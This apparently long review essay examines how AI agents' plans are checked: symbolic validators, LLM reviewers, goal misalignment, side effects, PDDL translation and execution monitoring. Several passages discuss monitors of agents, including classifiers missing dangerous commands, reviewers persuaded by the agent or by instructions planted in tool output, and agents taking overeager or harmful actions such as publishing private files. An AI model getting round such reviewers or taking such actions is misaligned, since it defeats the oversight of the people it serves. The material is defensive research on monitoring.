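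Results still vary by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, and the classical planner solved 30. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, the model solved 16 and the planner 31. The model's reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped there. In the other four, it solved 141 tasks with the original names and only 7 fewer with random ones.

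The best LLMs can now reliably solve simple planning problems, and their success no longer collapses when the names in a problem lose their meaning, so claims to the contrary from 2023 and 2024 are out of date for these models. Progress has been uneven, though. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), the best LLMs tested, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, succeeded on 63.4% of tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared LLMs working alone with a method that has them use PDDL, on four PlanBench test sets. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way, but GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6% with PDDL. GPT-5.4 also did much better with PDDL, reaching 100% on three of the four sets.

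Corrêa and colleagues still needed VAL to pick out the valid plans. An LLM also needs far more computing power than a classical planner, which often solves a task within seconds on one processor.

### How well models check plans

There is much less evidence on checking than on planning. Skill at one need not carry over to the other, since the version of GPT-4 that Stechly and colleagues tested solved some problems and then rejected its own correct answers. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared an LLM's judgements with people's on 50 individual steps and 50 final results. People agreed with the LLM about whether a step had achieved its purpose in 82% of cases, and about the final result in 86%. The LLM made these judgements after the agent had acted, when the outcome was visible, whereas a check before execution has to predict the outcome.

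LLMs have particular trouble with the order of steps. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), an LLM reviews a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The plans were written by small models and averaged 14 to 18 ordering mistakes each. With Claude as the reviewer, the system left nearly 40% fewer ordering mistakes than the best alternative method, but still about nine per plan.

Nguyen's *VerAct*, a single-author paper listed for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, makes the sharpest case against learned checks. When LLMs verified their own actions, performance fell by 41%, which Nguyen attributes mainly to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). In the VerAct system, an LLM proposes actions and a symbolic program verifies them. Over 28,080 episodes with four LLMs, this design succeeded 80.1% of the time and violated no constraints, while guardrails based on code generation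 succeeded 15.4% of the time.

The constraints include medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must happen before others. Suppose a patient may take four doses in any 24 hours and took them at 9 a.m., 1 p.m., 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. A reviewer that restarts the count at midnight would approve a fifth dose at 8 a.m. the next day, an hour too early. A program that counts the doses in the previous 24 hours would refuse it.

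Such rules already consist of numbers and sequences, so they suit a symbolic verifier. The result is less useful for a rule like "do not share private data", and the absence of violations applies only to the constraints that somebody encoded. Nguyen's abstract doesn't name the four LLMs, so the 41% may not apply to the newest ones. The figure is also for LLMs that verify their own actions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI use a separate reviewer.

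An LLM judge did well as a separate reviewer in *Jev-Guard* (2026), which tested it on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With the judge reviewing, the agent completed 57 of 64 normal tasks. In another 64 tasks with planted malicious instructions, no attack fully succeeded, and a supplementary checker found no partial violations in the 48 tasks it covered. The paper's own guard was faster and had the same safety record, but the agent completed only 51 normal tasks with it. Explicit rules about what the agent could touch supported both guards, so these results were not due to the judge alone.

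Simple programs can also do much of the checking. *VReAct* (2026) combined fixed tests with optional LLM judges in a pilot study of an 8-billion-parameter model answering multi-step questions. The fixed tests made eight of the nine corrections, at no extra cost. Nine corrections are weak evidence, but they suggest trying fixed tests before LLM judges.

### Fewer mistakes or different mistakes

How well a checker protects a particular agent depends on which bad plans the agent proposes, so the checker's average error rate isn't enough to judge it by. Suppose an LLM reviewer misses 30% of plans with arithmetic errors and 5% of plans that leak private data. A validator whose model includes numbers but nothing about privacy would catch all the arithmetic errors and miss all the leaks. The table shows how many of 100 bad plans would pass at these invented rates.

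| Check | Agent with 80 arithmetic errors and 20 leaks | Agent with 20 arithmetic errors and 80 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM reviewer | 25 | 10 |
| Validator | 20 | 80 |
| Both must approve | 1 | 4 |

The validator is slightly better for the first agent and much worse for the second. Requiring approval from both checks works far better than using either alone, because they fail on different plans. Two LLM reviewers with the same weakness in arithmetic would add much less protection, even if each had a lower average error rate than the validator. The drawback of a second check is that the agent also loses every good plan that either one wrongly refuses.

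A reviewer built on the same model as the agent is the most likely to share its mistakes. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when asked to criticise it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade code reviews by other Claude models, lists as a limitation that LLM evaluators can favour outputs like their own. TrustAgent's score dropped when GPT-4 inspected GPT-4, which fits this pattern. Jev-Guard is an exception, with no recorded violation when the same model served as agent and judge.

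Designers can remove one source of shared error by limiting what the reviewer reads. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, which might claim the user had already approved something. It also withholds the output of tools, where an attacker could plant instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Withholding it protects against persuasion, but not against gaps in knowledge that both models have from training.

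A fixed program makes a different kind of error. If a validator's model omits something, the validator gives the same wrong approval every time, but one correction to the model fixes every later case. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends fixed programs as guards partly because a person can see exactly why one blocked an action. These guards can confirm that a file exists or that a command has the right form, but they can't check meaning, and the paper suggests a second learned model as one way to do that.

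Human reviewers can make many of the same mistakes as a classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. People may do better at reviewing whole plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, although many of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous.

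## Does an approved goal capture what people want?

People sometimes reject a plan because it leads to something they don't want, even though every step would work. A validator can detect the unwanted result only if it conflicts with the approved goal. In the disk example, the agent can publish the private file because privacy isn't part of the goal.

### When a goal is misaligned

Mechergui and Sreedharan give this failure a formal definition. Write G for the goal a person states and G* for their true goal, which contains every fact they would insist on in the final state. T(π) is the state in which plan π ends, according to the agent's domain model. The stated goal is misaligned if there is some plan π for which:

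T(π) ⊇ G but T(π) ⊉ G*

Applying this to the disk requires adding a fact to the model for what the owner left out. Suppose a modeller adds the fact private, which is true at the start and which publishing makes false. The owner's true goal is then {backed-up, space-free, private}.

| Plan | Final state | Reaches the stated goal | Reaches the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive, then delete | {backed-up, space-free, private} | yes | yes |
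| publish, then delete | {backed-up, space-free} | yes | no |

A single bad plan is enough to make the goal misaligned, even though archiving first would satisfy the owner. Whether a goal is aligned also depends on what the agent can do. If the agent could only archive and delete, every plan that reached the stated goal would keep the file private, and the same goal would be aligned. Giving the agent a publishing tool therefore makes an approved goal misaligned, even though its wording hasn't changed. People who approve goals need to review them again whenever the agent gains an action.

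Mechergui and Sreedharan trace the problem to how people choose goals. A person imagines what the agent will do and states whatever seems necessary to get the right result. If they are wrong about the agent's abilities or the starting state, or fail to think through the consequences, they will leave requirements out of the goal. For example, an owner who believes the agent can only archive files has no reason to mention privacy.

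Their example is a household robot asked for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of a cupboard, but the user expected good ones. Asking "are you sure you only need tea?" would not help, because the user did not realise that the quality of the leaves was in question. Nobody asking for tea specifies that it should contain water, either, but people can answer a question about a particular fact, such as whether they would mind tea made without water.

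### Finding the missing facts

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm looks for the missing facts in an example plan from the user. The plan has to achieve everything the user wants, given what the user believes about the agent. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the agent may be unable to carry out the plan. In the tea example, the user describes fetching a ladder, climbing it, taking the good leaves and making tea, without knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders.

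A program simulates the example plan in the user's picture and records the final state, S. This state contains the whole true goal, along with incidental facts such as where the ladder ended up. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The planner checks whether the agent can reach the stated goal at all. If not, the algorithm stops.
2. The planner looks for a plan that reaches every fact in S. Such a plan must also reach the true goal, so the agent can use it without asking anything.
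3. If there is no such plan, the program ranks the unstated facts in S by how useful an answer would be, and asks the user about the first.
4. If the user wants that fact, the program adds it to the goal. If the agent can't reach the enlarged goal, the algorithm reports that no plan exists.
5. If the user doesn't care about the fact, the program drops it and looks for a plan that reaches the goal and all the facts it has not yet asked about. If there is one, the agent uses it.
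6. Otherwise the program asks about the next fact. When none are left, the planner looks for a plan that reaches the facts the user has confirmed.

The ranking uses an estimate of how likely the user is to want each fact f:

p(f) ∝ e^(−β|C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

C counts the steps in a plan. π_H is the user's example, and π_f is the shortest plan that, in the user's picture, reaches both the stated goal and f. β controls how strongly the program assumes that people plan efficiently. Someone who wanted just any tea would not have bothered with a ladder. Wanting the good leaves explains the extra steps, so the program gives it a high probability. Wanting the ladder to be used explains them equally well, so the program has to ask. Once the user says the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can get the good leaves another way. Over ten runs of this example, the program asked 4.2 questions on average and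 never more than 8.

The disk is an easier case. If the owner gives "archive, then delete" as an example, the expected final state is {backed-up, space-free, private}. The agent can make all three facts true, so step 2 rules out publishing without asking the owner anything, even though the owner never mentioned privacy. This works only if the model includes "private" as a fact.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from planning competitions. They created each stated goal by deleting one fact from the problem's original goal. To simulate a user who misunderstands the domain, they deleted preconditions and negative effects from the domain model. The table compares the number of questions the program asked with the number of facts it could have asked about.

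| Domain | Facts to ask about | Problems needing no questions (of 5) | Average questions in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 3–8 | 0 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog | 21–26 | 4 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 | 6.7 and 14.0 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Rover | 42–69 | 4 | 29.3 |

Thirteen problems needed no questions, but in Blocks World the program asked about nearly everything. The simulated users answered every question correctly, and the program had an exact description of how they misunderstood the robot. A real person who faces 29 questions may start agreeing without thinking. The simulated users' only mistakes were thinking that actions were easier or less destructive than they were. None of them overlooked an action the robot could take, which was the disk owner's mistake.

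### Changing the environment instead

When a person misunderstands what an agent can do, another approach is to remove the possibilities they overlooked. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a greenhouse where someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know it can use a hose. The robot sprays the lamps with the hose, and they shatter and set the plants on fire.

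Goal state divergence is the set of facts that are true in either the expected or the actual final state, but not in both. If the disk owner expects archiving and the agent publishes, the divergence is {private}, which has size 1. The person's intended plan may be unknown, so Sikes and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the size. The upper limit is the largest divergence between any plan that works in the person's picture and any plan that works in the agent's model, and the lower limit is the smallest. In the disk example, if the owner doesn't know about publishing, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is 0.

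An ordinary planner can find both limits if the person's model and the agent's model are combined into one problem. It makes a plan in each model and compares the final states fact by fact. It finds the largest divergence when each agreement carries a large penalty, and the smallest when each disagreement does.

The designer then looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the limits low enough. Removing the disk agent's publishing tool lowers the upper limit to 0, so every valid plan now ends as the owner expects. In the greenhouse, moving the hose further away would make the robot less likely to use it, but only removing the hose would lower the upper limit, because otherwise a plan to fetch it still exists.

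Sikes and colleagues' algorithm found the smallest set of changes about 1.5 to 5 times faster than a program that tried the possible sets in turn. The researchers had adjusted the test problems so that a perfect set existed, and no people took part, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real workplace can be arranged this way. Removing a tool also stops the agent from doing any task that needs it. The divergence measure counts every fact equally, so a misplaced hose adds as much as a burning plant.

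### Side effects and learned models

Planning researchers rarely had to worry about incomplete goals. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) explain in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together. They included only the facts that mattered for the task, so the goal described which parts of the modelled world should change and which should not. For example, someone building a robot's model by hand has to think about what the robot might drive into.

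This match can fail when a program learns the model from data. The model may contain thousands of facts, and the person stating the goal may not know that "private" is one of them. They may misunderstand what a fact means, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". They may also expect the planner to use common sense, as a person would. Klassen and colleagues think such mismatches will become more common if learned models make planners available to untrained users, or if software turns ordinary instructions into goals.

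They define a side effect as any real-world change that running the plan causes and that the goal does not explicitly specify. This includes harmless changes. Removing the file from the disk is a side effect of the owner's preferred plan, because the goal doesn't include on-disk. Since the definition covers changes in the real world and not just in the model, a plan can have side effects that the planner cannot represent. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that every model, whether hand-written or learned, leaves something out.

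A large vocabulary also helps, because if the model contains a fact for privacy, a planner can avoid changing it even if nobody put it in the goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest method, choosing the valid plan that changes the fewest facts outside the goal. A planner can do this by treating every fact about the starting state as a soft goal, which a plan may violate for a penalty.

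On the disk, archiving and then deleting the file changes one such fact, on-disk. Publishing and then deleting it changes two, on-disk and private, so the planner picks archiving. But suppose a learned model includes three more effects of archiving: compressing the file, creating a folder and updating an index. Archiving first now changes four facts and publishing first still changes two, so the planner publishes the private file. It does this because it counts every change equally, however much the change matters. A designer could give privacy more weight than the index, but would have to think of privacy first, and the method was supposed to make that unnecessary.

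A test problem in the same paper shows this difficulty in a case where the plan affects others. A robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. Cleaning any square removes one change, so a simple count of changes doesn't favor cleaning the squares the animals need.

Klassen and colleagues therefore propose counting the goals that the plan puts out of reach for others. If the truck drives straight to the factory, a beaver can no longer reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon can no longer reach a fountain. Cleaning the right squares reduces the loss from three goals to one. Counting lost goals works well for blocked paths, but it requires a list of what others may want. It is poorly suited to privacy leaks because publishing a file mostly gives strangers a new ability rather than taking one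 away. The planner would reject a plan to publish the file only if the list included the owner's wish to keep it confidential later. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2022) treat unintended changes to what others know or believe as a separate kind of side effect, and they claim to avoid the harmful ones only in some cases.

A stricter rule accepts a plan only if all its results are on a list of acceptable ones. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) filters plans this way. In its example, the filter excludes a plan that reaches the goal because the plan also makes true a fact outside the agent's acceptable set. If publishing made a fact called "public" true in the disk model, the filter would reject publishing even if nobody had foreseen it. It would also reject archiving until somebody added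 the new folder and index entry to the list. Wrongly rejecting an irreversible action is better than wrongly allowing one, but with a learned model containing thousands of facts, the filter would reject a great many plans.

### Can the learned score supply what the goal omits?

A supporter of joint search could answer that the goal was never meant to be complete. The check removes plans that don't work, and the learned score, which reflects many preferences that nobody wrote down, chooses among the rest.

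Choosing the best-scoring valid plan works if the person wants that plan. In the disk case, it failed while publishing scored higher than archiving, and worked once the score reflected people's objections to leaks. Checking plans first makes a good learned score easier to achieve, because the score only has to rank a good plan first among the valid ones.

Ranking plans can't help when every valid plan is bad. If the private store is offline, publishing the file and then deleting it is the only way to reach the approved goal, so an agent that runs the highest-scoring valid plan will publish the file, however low that score is. The owner needs to add either another fact to the goal or a rule that sends such cases to a person.

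The score can also be wrong about valid plans. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of faulty reward, all of which could affect the disk agent. The score might give privacy too little weight compared with speed. It might measure the wrong thing, such as whether the word "public" appears in the plan. Or it might measure the right thing in too few cases, such as privacy for photographs but not for medical records.

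Mechergui and Sreedharan's argument raises a deeper difficulty, because people compare plans using the same mistaken picture of the agent that they use to set goals. If raters don't know that anyone can read the server host-7, they will prefer a plan that copies the file there when it is quicker, and a score trained on their comparisons will reproduce the mistake. The learned score reliably fills in missing facts only when the raters understood consequences that the person stating the goal overlooked. That is plausible for common situations, such as posting private files on a website, but much less so for a company's own unusual tools.

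Klassen and colleagues suggest using learned knowledge earlier, by building general collections of human preferences and social norms that planners could use to add facts to a person's goal. For the disk, a planner might use such a collection to add "private" to the goal before planning starts. The owner could read and approve the addition, and the validator would then enforce it.

### GRACE and approval by reasons

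A person who approves goals has to remember privacy every time a task involves a private file. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose writing down the reason to protect privacy once and applying it to every task. They think learned values alone are too opaque for this. They point to Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, which predicted people's judgements accurately but had systematic biases.

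GRACE uses three modules to decide what an agent does. A Moral Module applies written rules to the situation to determine which types of action are permitted. The original agent, which can be a neural network, chooses a specific action. A Guard then blocks that action if it doesn't fit a permitted type. Each type is a description such as "protect this data", written as a logical formula about a whole course of events. Each rule links a reason to a type, for example "if data is sensitive, protect it", and a priority order settles some of the conflicts between rules. Outside the system, a Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, criticises particular actions and gives reasons.

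*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* describes an imaginary therapy chatbot that starts with two rules. It must protect sensitive data and follow patients' explicit wishes, which take priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is sensitive, so the only permitted type of action is to protect it. The chatbot does nothing, and the Guard approves because doing nothing reveals no data.

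The advisor objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, which had caused the mistake. Later, a patient sends a similar message but asks the chatbot not to intervene, so reporting the risk conflicts with following the patient's wish. The advisor's correction did not rank these two rules, because nobody had expressed a wish in the earlier case. GRACE therefore permits either action, and the chatbot decides. In the example it chooses to call for help, and the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service, but the Guard would also have let it follow the patient's wish.

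The first case also shows a drawback of learning from criticism, because the advisor corrects the rules only after the chatbot has failed to act, which may be too late for that patient. An owner who approves a goal before the agent acts can add the missing fact in time, but only if they think of it.

On the disk, the rule "if a file is private, protect it" would block publishing a private file in every task, even when privacy isn't part of the goal. Because the rule applies at every step, it would also block a plan that publishes the file and takes it down before the end. A person who disagrees with a refusal can see the reason for it and challenge that reason, which is harder with a bare list of facts.

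GRACE doesn't replace the approved goal, though. With only the privacy rule, the Guard would let the agent do nothing, or delete the only copy of the file, since deletion reveals nothing. Adding a separate rule about keeping a copy may not be enough, because the Guard, as Jahn and colleagues define it, accepts an action that fits any one permitted type. The designer would need to combine privacy and backup into a single requirement. The validator, by contrast, rejects any plan that misses even one fact in the goal. A designer could use the validator to test each plan against the approved goal and the Guard to apply the general rules to each action.

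GRACE must also recognise that a file is private and that a particular upload would expose it. Jahn and colleagues let neural networks help interpret what the agent observes, and they accept that matching a single action to a type may be "probabilistic at best". They have built one proof of concept for reinforcement learning and another for LLMs. A full implementation is in development. Planned tests will measure how reliably agents keep to the rules, how much performance they lose, and whether real human overseers can give the advice the system needs.

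## Can the planner's model be made accurate enough?

A validator can accept a plan that fails to achieve the approved goal, even if that goal includes every fact the owner cares about. The validator predicts the plan's final state from the starting state, preconditions and effects in the planner's model, so an error in any of these can make the prediction wrong.

Suppose the private store in the disk example mirrors the disk, so it keeps a copy of the file only while the original exists, and the modeller doesn't know this. Deleting the file then makes both `on-disk` and `backed-up` false, but in the model it makes only `on-disk` false.

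| Step | State the model predicts | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| start | {on-disk} | {on-disk} |
| archive | {on-disk, backed-up} | {on-disk, backed-up} |
| delete | {backed-up, space-free} | {space-free} |

The plan is valid in the model, but running it destroys the file. A single missing entry in one action's list is enough to cause this. A better planner or a second validator would not catch the error, because both would use the same list.

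### Translating ordinary language into PDDL

Most people who might use a planner can't write PDDL, so designers often use an LLM to translate for them. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the main bottleneck for formal checks on agents. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning, although nearly all were well-formed PDDL. They rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", partly because it comes from a single benchmark.

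That benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), uses three simple domains: Blocks World, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Floor Tile (robots paint tiles). The LLM receives the domain file and an English description of a task, then writes the task file, which contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. Because the domain file is supplied, the scores don't measure whether the LLM can write correct preconditions and effects. Dantas and colleagues use the scores to warn about models with wrong preconditions and effects, but such errors, including the one in the mirrored store, need separate evidence.

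Two task files can describe the same task in different text, because people can write the same goal in many ways. With two blocks, the goal "b1 is on b2" implies that b2 is on the table, b1 has nothing on top and the robot's hand is empty, so a file that lists all four facts describes the same task as one that lists only the first. Zuo and colleagues' program therefore adds to each goal every fact the goal implies. It then represents each file as a graph, with points for the objects and facts and lines connecting each fact to its objects. Two files are equivalent if renaming the objects turns one graph into the other. If the description leaves open which blocks to use, the program compares the starting states and the goals separately, so any suitable choice of blocks counts as correct.

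Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2, all models from 2024. A parser could read 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% matched the intended task. About 70% were therefore solvable but didn't match. A validator given one of these files would check the plan against the wrong task and could still approve it. The largest Gemma model had the best result after further training on examples from the benchmark, with 34.2% of its files matching the intended task.

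Some of those mismatches were less serious than they sound. The LLMs often declared object types that the supplied domain file did not use, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error. The benchmark's English descriptions of Floor Tile tasks also had two undocumented defects, according to *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026). A Haiku model got 22 of 100 Floor Tile tasks right and a Sonnet model got 40, far below their results in the other two domains, and inspecting the failures by hand revealed the defects. Floor Tile supplies 6,172 of the benchmark's 15,943 test tasks, so the defects could have lowered the original scores noticeably.

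Newer models do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave each LLM up to three attempts at a task file. After a failed attempt, the LLM received errors from a parser, a planner, VAL and a second LLM acting as a critic. The table shows the percentage of final files that matched the reference, with about 60 tasks per column. "With example" means the prompt included one solved task from the same domain.

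| Model | Planetarium | Planetarium, with example | Numbers and durations | Numbers and durations, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27 | 42 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93 | 98 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 22 |

The 24.8% figure is therefore out of date for the strongest models on simple tasks. However, a perfect score on 60 tasks is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%, and the descriptions in these benchmarks are much closer to PDDL than ordinary requests are.

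The last two columns use a stricter test, in which every object, starting fact and goal fact must match the reference after renaming, as must the quantity to minimise or maximise. A file can fail this test and still describe the task correctly, so the low scores understate accuracy by an unknown amount. But Rosa and colleagues found real errors in such files, including missing starting values and missing instructions about what to minimise, both of which an agent that handles money or fuel would need.

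Without a reference file, a designer has to rely on the parser, planner, validator and critic. On Planetarium, with an example in the prompt, a fifth of GPT-4.1-mini's files passed all of these checks but did not match the intended task. Rosa and colleagues also had a person judge 24 files. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. Wrong criticism can also make files worse. On a set of delivery, depot and satellite problems, 67% of GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts matched the reference, compared with 57% of its repaired versions.

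*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses more realistic requests, 90 goals written by a company's employees. More than half came from people who had never modelled in PDDL and had not seen the domain models. PDDL cannot express 45 of the 90, and for those a translator should report that it can't write the goal. If it instead writes the nearest goal that PDDL allows, the validator will enforce a goal the user didn't ask for.

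LLMs that translate safety rules into temporal logic can also write well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that leading LLMs write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. Some translation tools reduce these errors by asking the user about ambiguous requirements or by breaking long ones into parts.

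### Three ways to get a domain model

An expert can write the domain model by hand, which is manageable for small domains. The competition version of Floor Tile has ten kinds of fact and seven actions, and the rules that check a household robot's plans in SAGE take about 250 lines. A person can read all of that, but won't learn from it any fact the model leaves out, such as that a store mirrors a disk.

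Experts also simplify models on purpose. Zuo and colleagues left out of their Floor Tile model whether a tile is clear, so its robots never block each other. This makes sense in a test of translation, but if a designer reused the model to check real robots, it could approve a plan that sends two robots to the same tile.

An LLM can write the first draft of the planner's model instead. Guan and colleagues did this in 2023, according to Rosa and colleagues, and improved the drafts with PDDL validators and human corrections. People still had to find the errors, but they didn't have to write the model from scratch.

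More recent systems try to work without human help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, an LLM turns a request into a structured list of agents, goals and constraints, then writes both the domain file and the task file. A planner looks for a plan, and a validator reports errors. The LLM uses these reports to choose a specialised prompt for the next repair, such as one for fixing syntax, checking the order of events or looking for missing constraints. It can also write a new prompt for the specific problem. The system allows up to four rounds. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it used an average of 2.2 repair calls per problem on PlanBench and 3.2 on a set of scheduling and travel tasks.

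With GPT-5.4, the system did very well on PlanBench but solved only 3.3% of the trip-planning problems. Part of that failure comes from an ambiguity about how to count travel days. Suppose someone wants three days in Paris and four in Nice. The benchmark counts the day of travel as a day in both cities, so the trip takes six days. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure, which makes seven. Both readings are reasonable, and a validator can't rule out either one because each produces a consistent model.

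Using PDDL can also make a capable LLM perform worse. On long Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes along a corridor, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by itself and 20% with the PDDL system. An LLM judge scored the results on PlanBench and the scheduling and travel tasks. Its scores for the same set of GPT-5.4 answers varied by up to 12 points between runs, so small differences on these tasks mean little.

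Automatic repair carries a further risk when the model is used as a safeguard. If no plan exists, an LLM can make one possible by dropping a precondition, which removes the planner's error even if the action really does require that precondition. The system instructs the LLM to check for weak goals and for constraints that the model postpones rather than enforces. This may help, but the LLM is then judging its own reading of the request. For a pre-execution check, a person should at least approve every change that makes an action easier to take.

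A program can also learn the model from experience, by recording the state before and after each action and working out what the action requires and changes. This could reveal the mirrored store if the records include someone deleting a file that had a copy there. The model is most likely to stay wrong about actions that people rarely take, which often include irreversible ones.

Results so far are uneven. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) gave LLMs faulty domain models along with traces, which are records of action sequences. It scored the repairs from 0 to 1 by combining the share of proposed changes that were correct with the share of needed changes that the LLM found. A 20-billion-parameter LLM scored 1 on Floor Tile, 0.75 on a logistics domain and 0.08 on GED. The Freecell input exceeded this LLM's limit. A larger LLM in the same family returned unusable output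 on several domains that the smaller one could repair.

A program can also try actions and see what happens instead of waiting for records. Exploration Walk, an earlier method, uses random sequences of actions to find errors in an LLM's draft. When both methods used GPT-4o, Exploration Walk solved no problems in Floor Tile, while the end-to-end system solved 43.7%. Neither solved any in a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies. Random trials also need a setting where mistakes do no harm. On the owner's real disk, a program would have to risk the file to learn what deletion does to the backup.

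### Comparing predictions with what happens

No model will be perfect, so a careful agent keeps checking after the plan has passed the planner's check. In execution monitoring, a program observes the world after each action and compares it with what the model predicted. If they differ, the agent stops, or the planner searches for a new plan from the observed state. The tool-using agent that Shrestha and colleagues built does this when a call fails, and DARLING replans when an action takes the robot somewhere unexpected.

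Suppose archiving fails without an error message. The model predicts {on-disk, backed-up}, but the program finds only {on-disk}. The agent still has the original, so it can archive the file again or ask for help. With the mirrored store, the first observation matches the prediction, so the agent deletes the file. The program then finds {space-free} instead of {backed-up, space-free}, too late to recover the file.

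The table shows how monitoring deals with different errors on the disk.

| Error in the model | Example | Result of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting state | The inventory lists a backup that someone has wiped | In time, if the program looks before the first action |
| Effect that doesn't happen | Archiving fails silently | In time to prevent the deletion |
| Missing precondition | Archiving needs a network connection | The action fails, and the planner tries another way |
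| Missing effect of an irreversible action | Deleting the file also removes its copy | Too late |
| Missing fact | Publishing exposes private data | No mismatch, because the program compares only facts in the model |
| Unnecessary precondition | Deleting supposedly needs a network connection | No mismatch, because the agent never tries the action |

Monitoring prevents harm only when the mismatch appears before the irreversible action. A designer can sometimes arrange this by splitting the action into a reversible step and a final one. The agent could move the file to a recycle bin, check that the copy still exists, and then empty the bin. If the store drops its copy when the original leaves its folder, the agent can restore the original from the bin. The agent could also delete a worthless file first and see whether its copy survives. A payment to a stranger or a dose of medicine has no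 reversible first step.

Some monitors are designed to predict violations earlier. ProbGuard, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues survey, learns from recorded runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. It needs records of earlier runs in the same setting, so it helps little with an action that no agent has taken there before.

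Observations can also be wrong. A program that checks for a copy by reading the store's index may find an entry for a file that is no longer there. Before an irreversible action, the agent should check the fact as directly as possible, for example by opening the copy and comparing its contents with the original.

### When a model is good enough for a task

Finding a plan or passing a validator shows only that the model is consistent enough to use. Running the actions and comparing the results with the model's predictions gives better evidence of accuracy. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to this. The system receives a task description with action names, objects, starting states and goals, but has to work out the preconditions and effects itself. A program then runs the resulting plan in a simulated environment with its own rules, so a model that is only self-consistent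 can fail.

Tests should look for two kinds of error. The model is too permissive if a plan passes the check but fails in the environment, and too strict if a plan fails the check but works in the environment. For translations, Rosa and colleagues suggest a related test of whether plans made for the generated task also work for the reference task.

The number of tests matters too. As with the disk policy, about 3,000 runs of an action without a mismatch would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. A plan of ten such actions would then have at most about a 1% chance of any going wrong. But if none of the test machines had a mirrored store, 3,000 successful deletions would be no evidence about the owner's machine.

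An action's acceptable error rate depends on what happens when the model is wrong. If archiving fails once in a hundred attempts, monitoring catches the failure and the agent loses a few seconds. The same rate would be unacceptable for deleting the only copy of a file. Engineers should therefore spend most of their testing on actions that cannot be undone, and deliberately include unusual settings. They also need people to inspect the final states, because comparing only the facts in the model cannot reveal a fact the model leaves out.

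A fixed set of software tools suits this kind of testing. The list of actions is short, a program can read most of the state exactly, and engineers can reset a copy of the system after every run. When a supplier releases a new version of a tool, engineers can repeat the tests before the agent uses that version. But a remote service can change without notice, and a copy may lack an unusual configuration that causes trouble on the real system.

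In a household, the action "pick up" has different preconditions and effects for a mug, a wet glass and a sleeping cat. Cameras miss things, people move objects between steps, and a robot can't repeat a trial thousands of times if failures break glasses. A designer can still test a narrow task, such as moving known containers between two shelves, and restrict the robot to it. A policy that affects a whole society is harder to model because researchers can't experiment on a copy of that society. They can compare a model with past events, but those events happened under different policies, and the most important effects may take years to appear.

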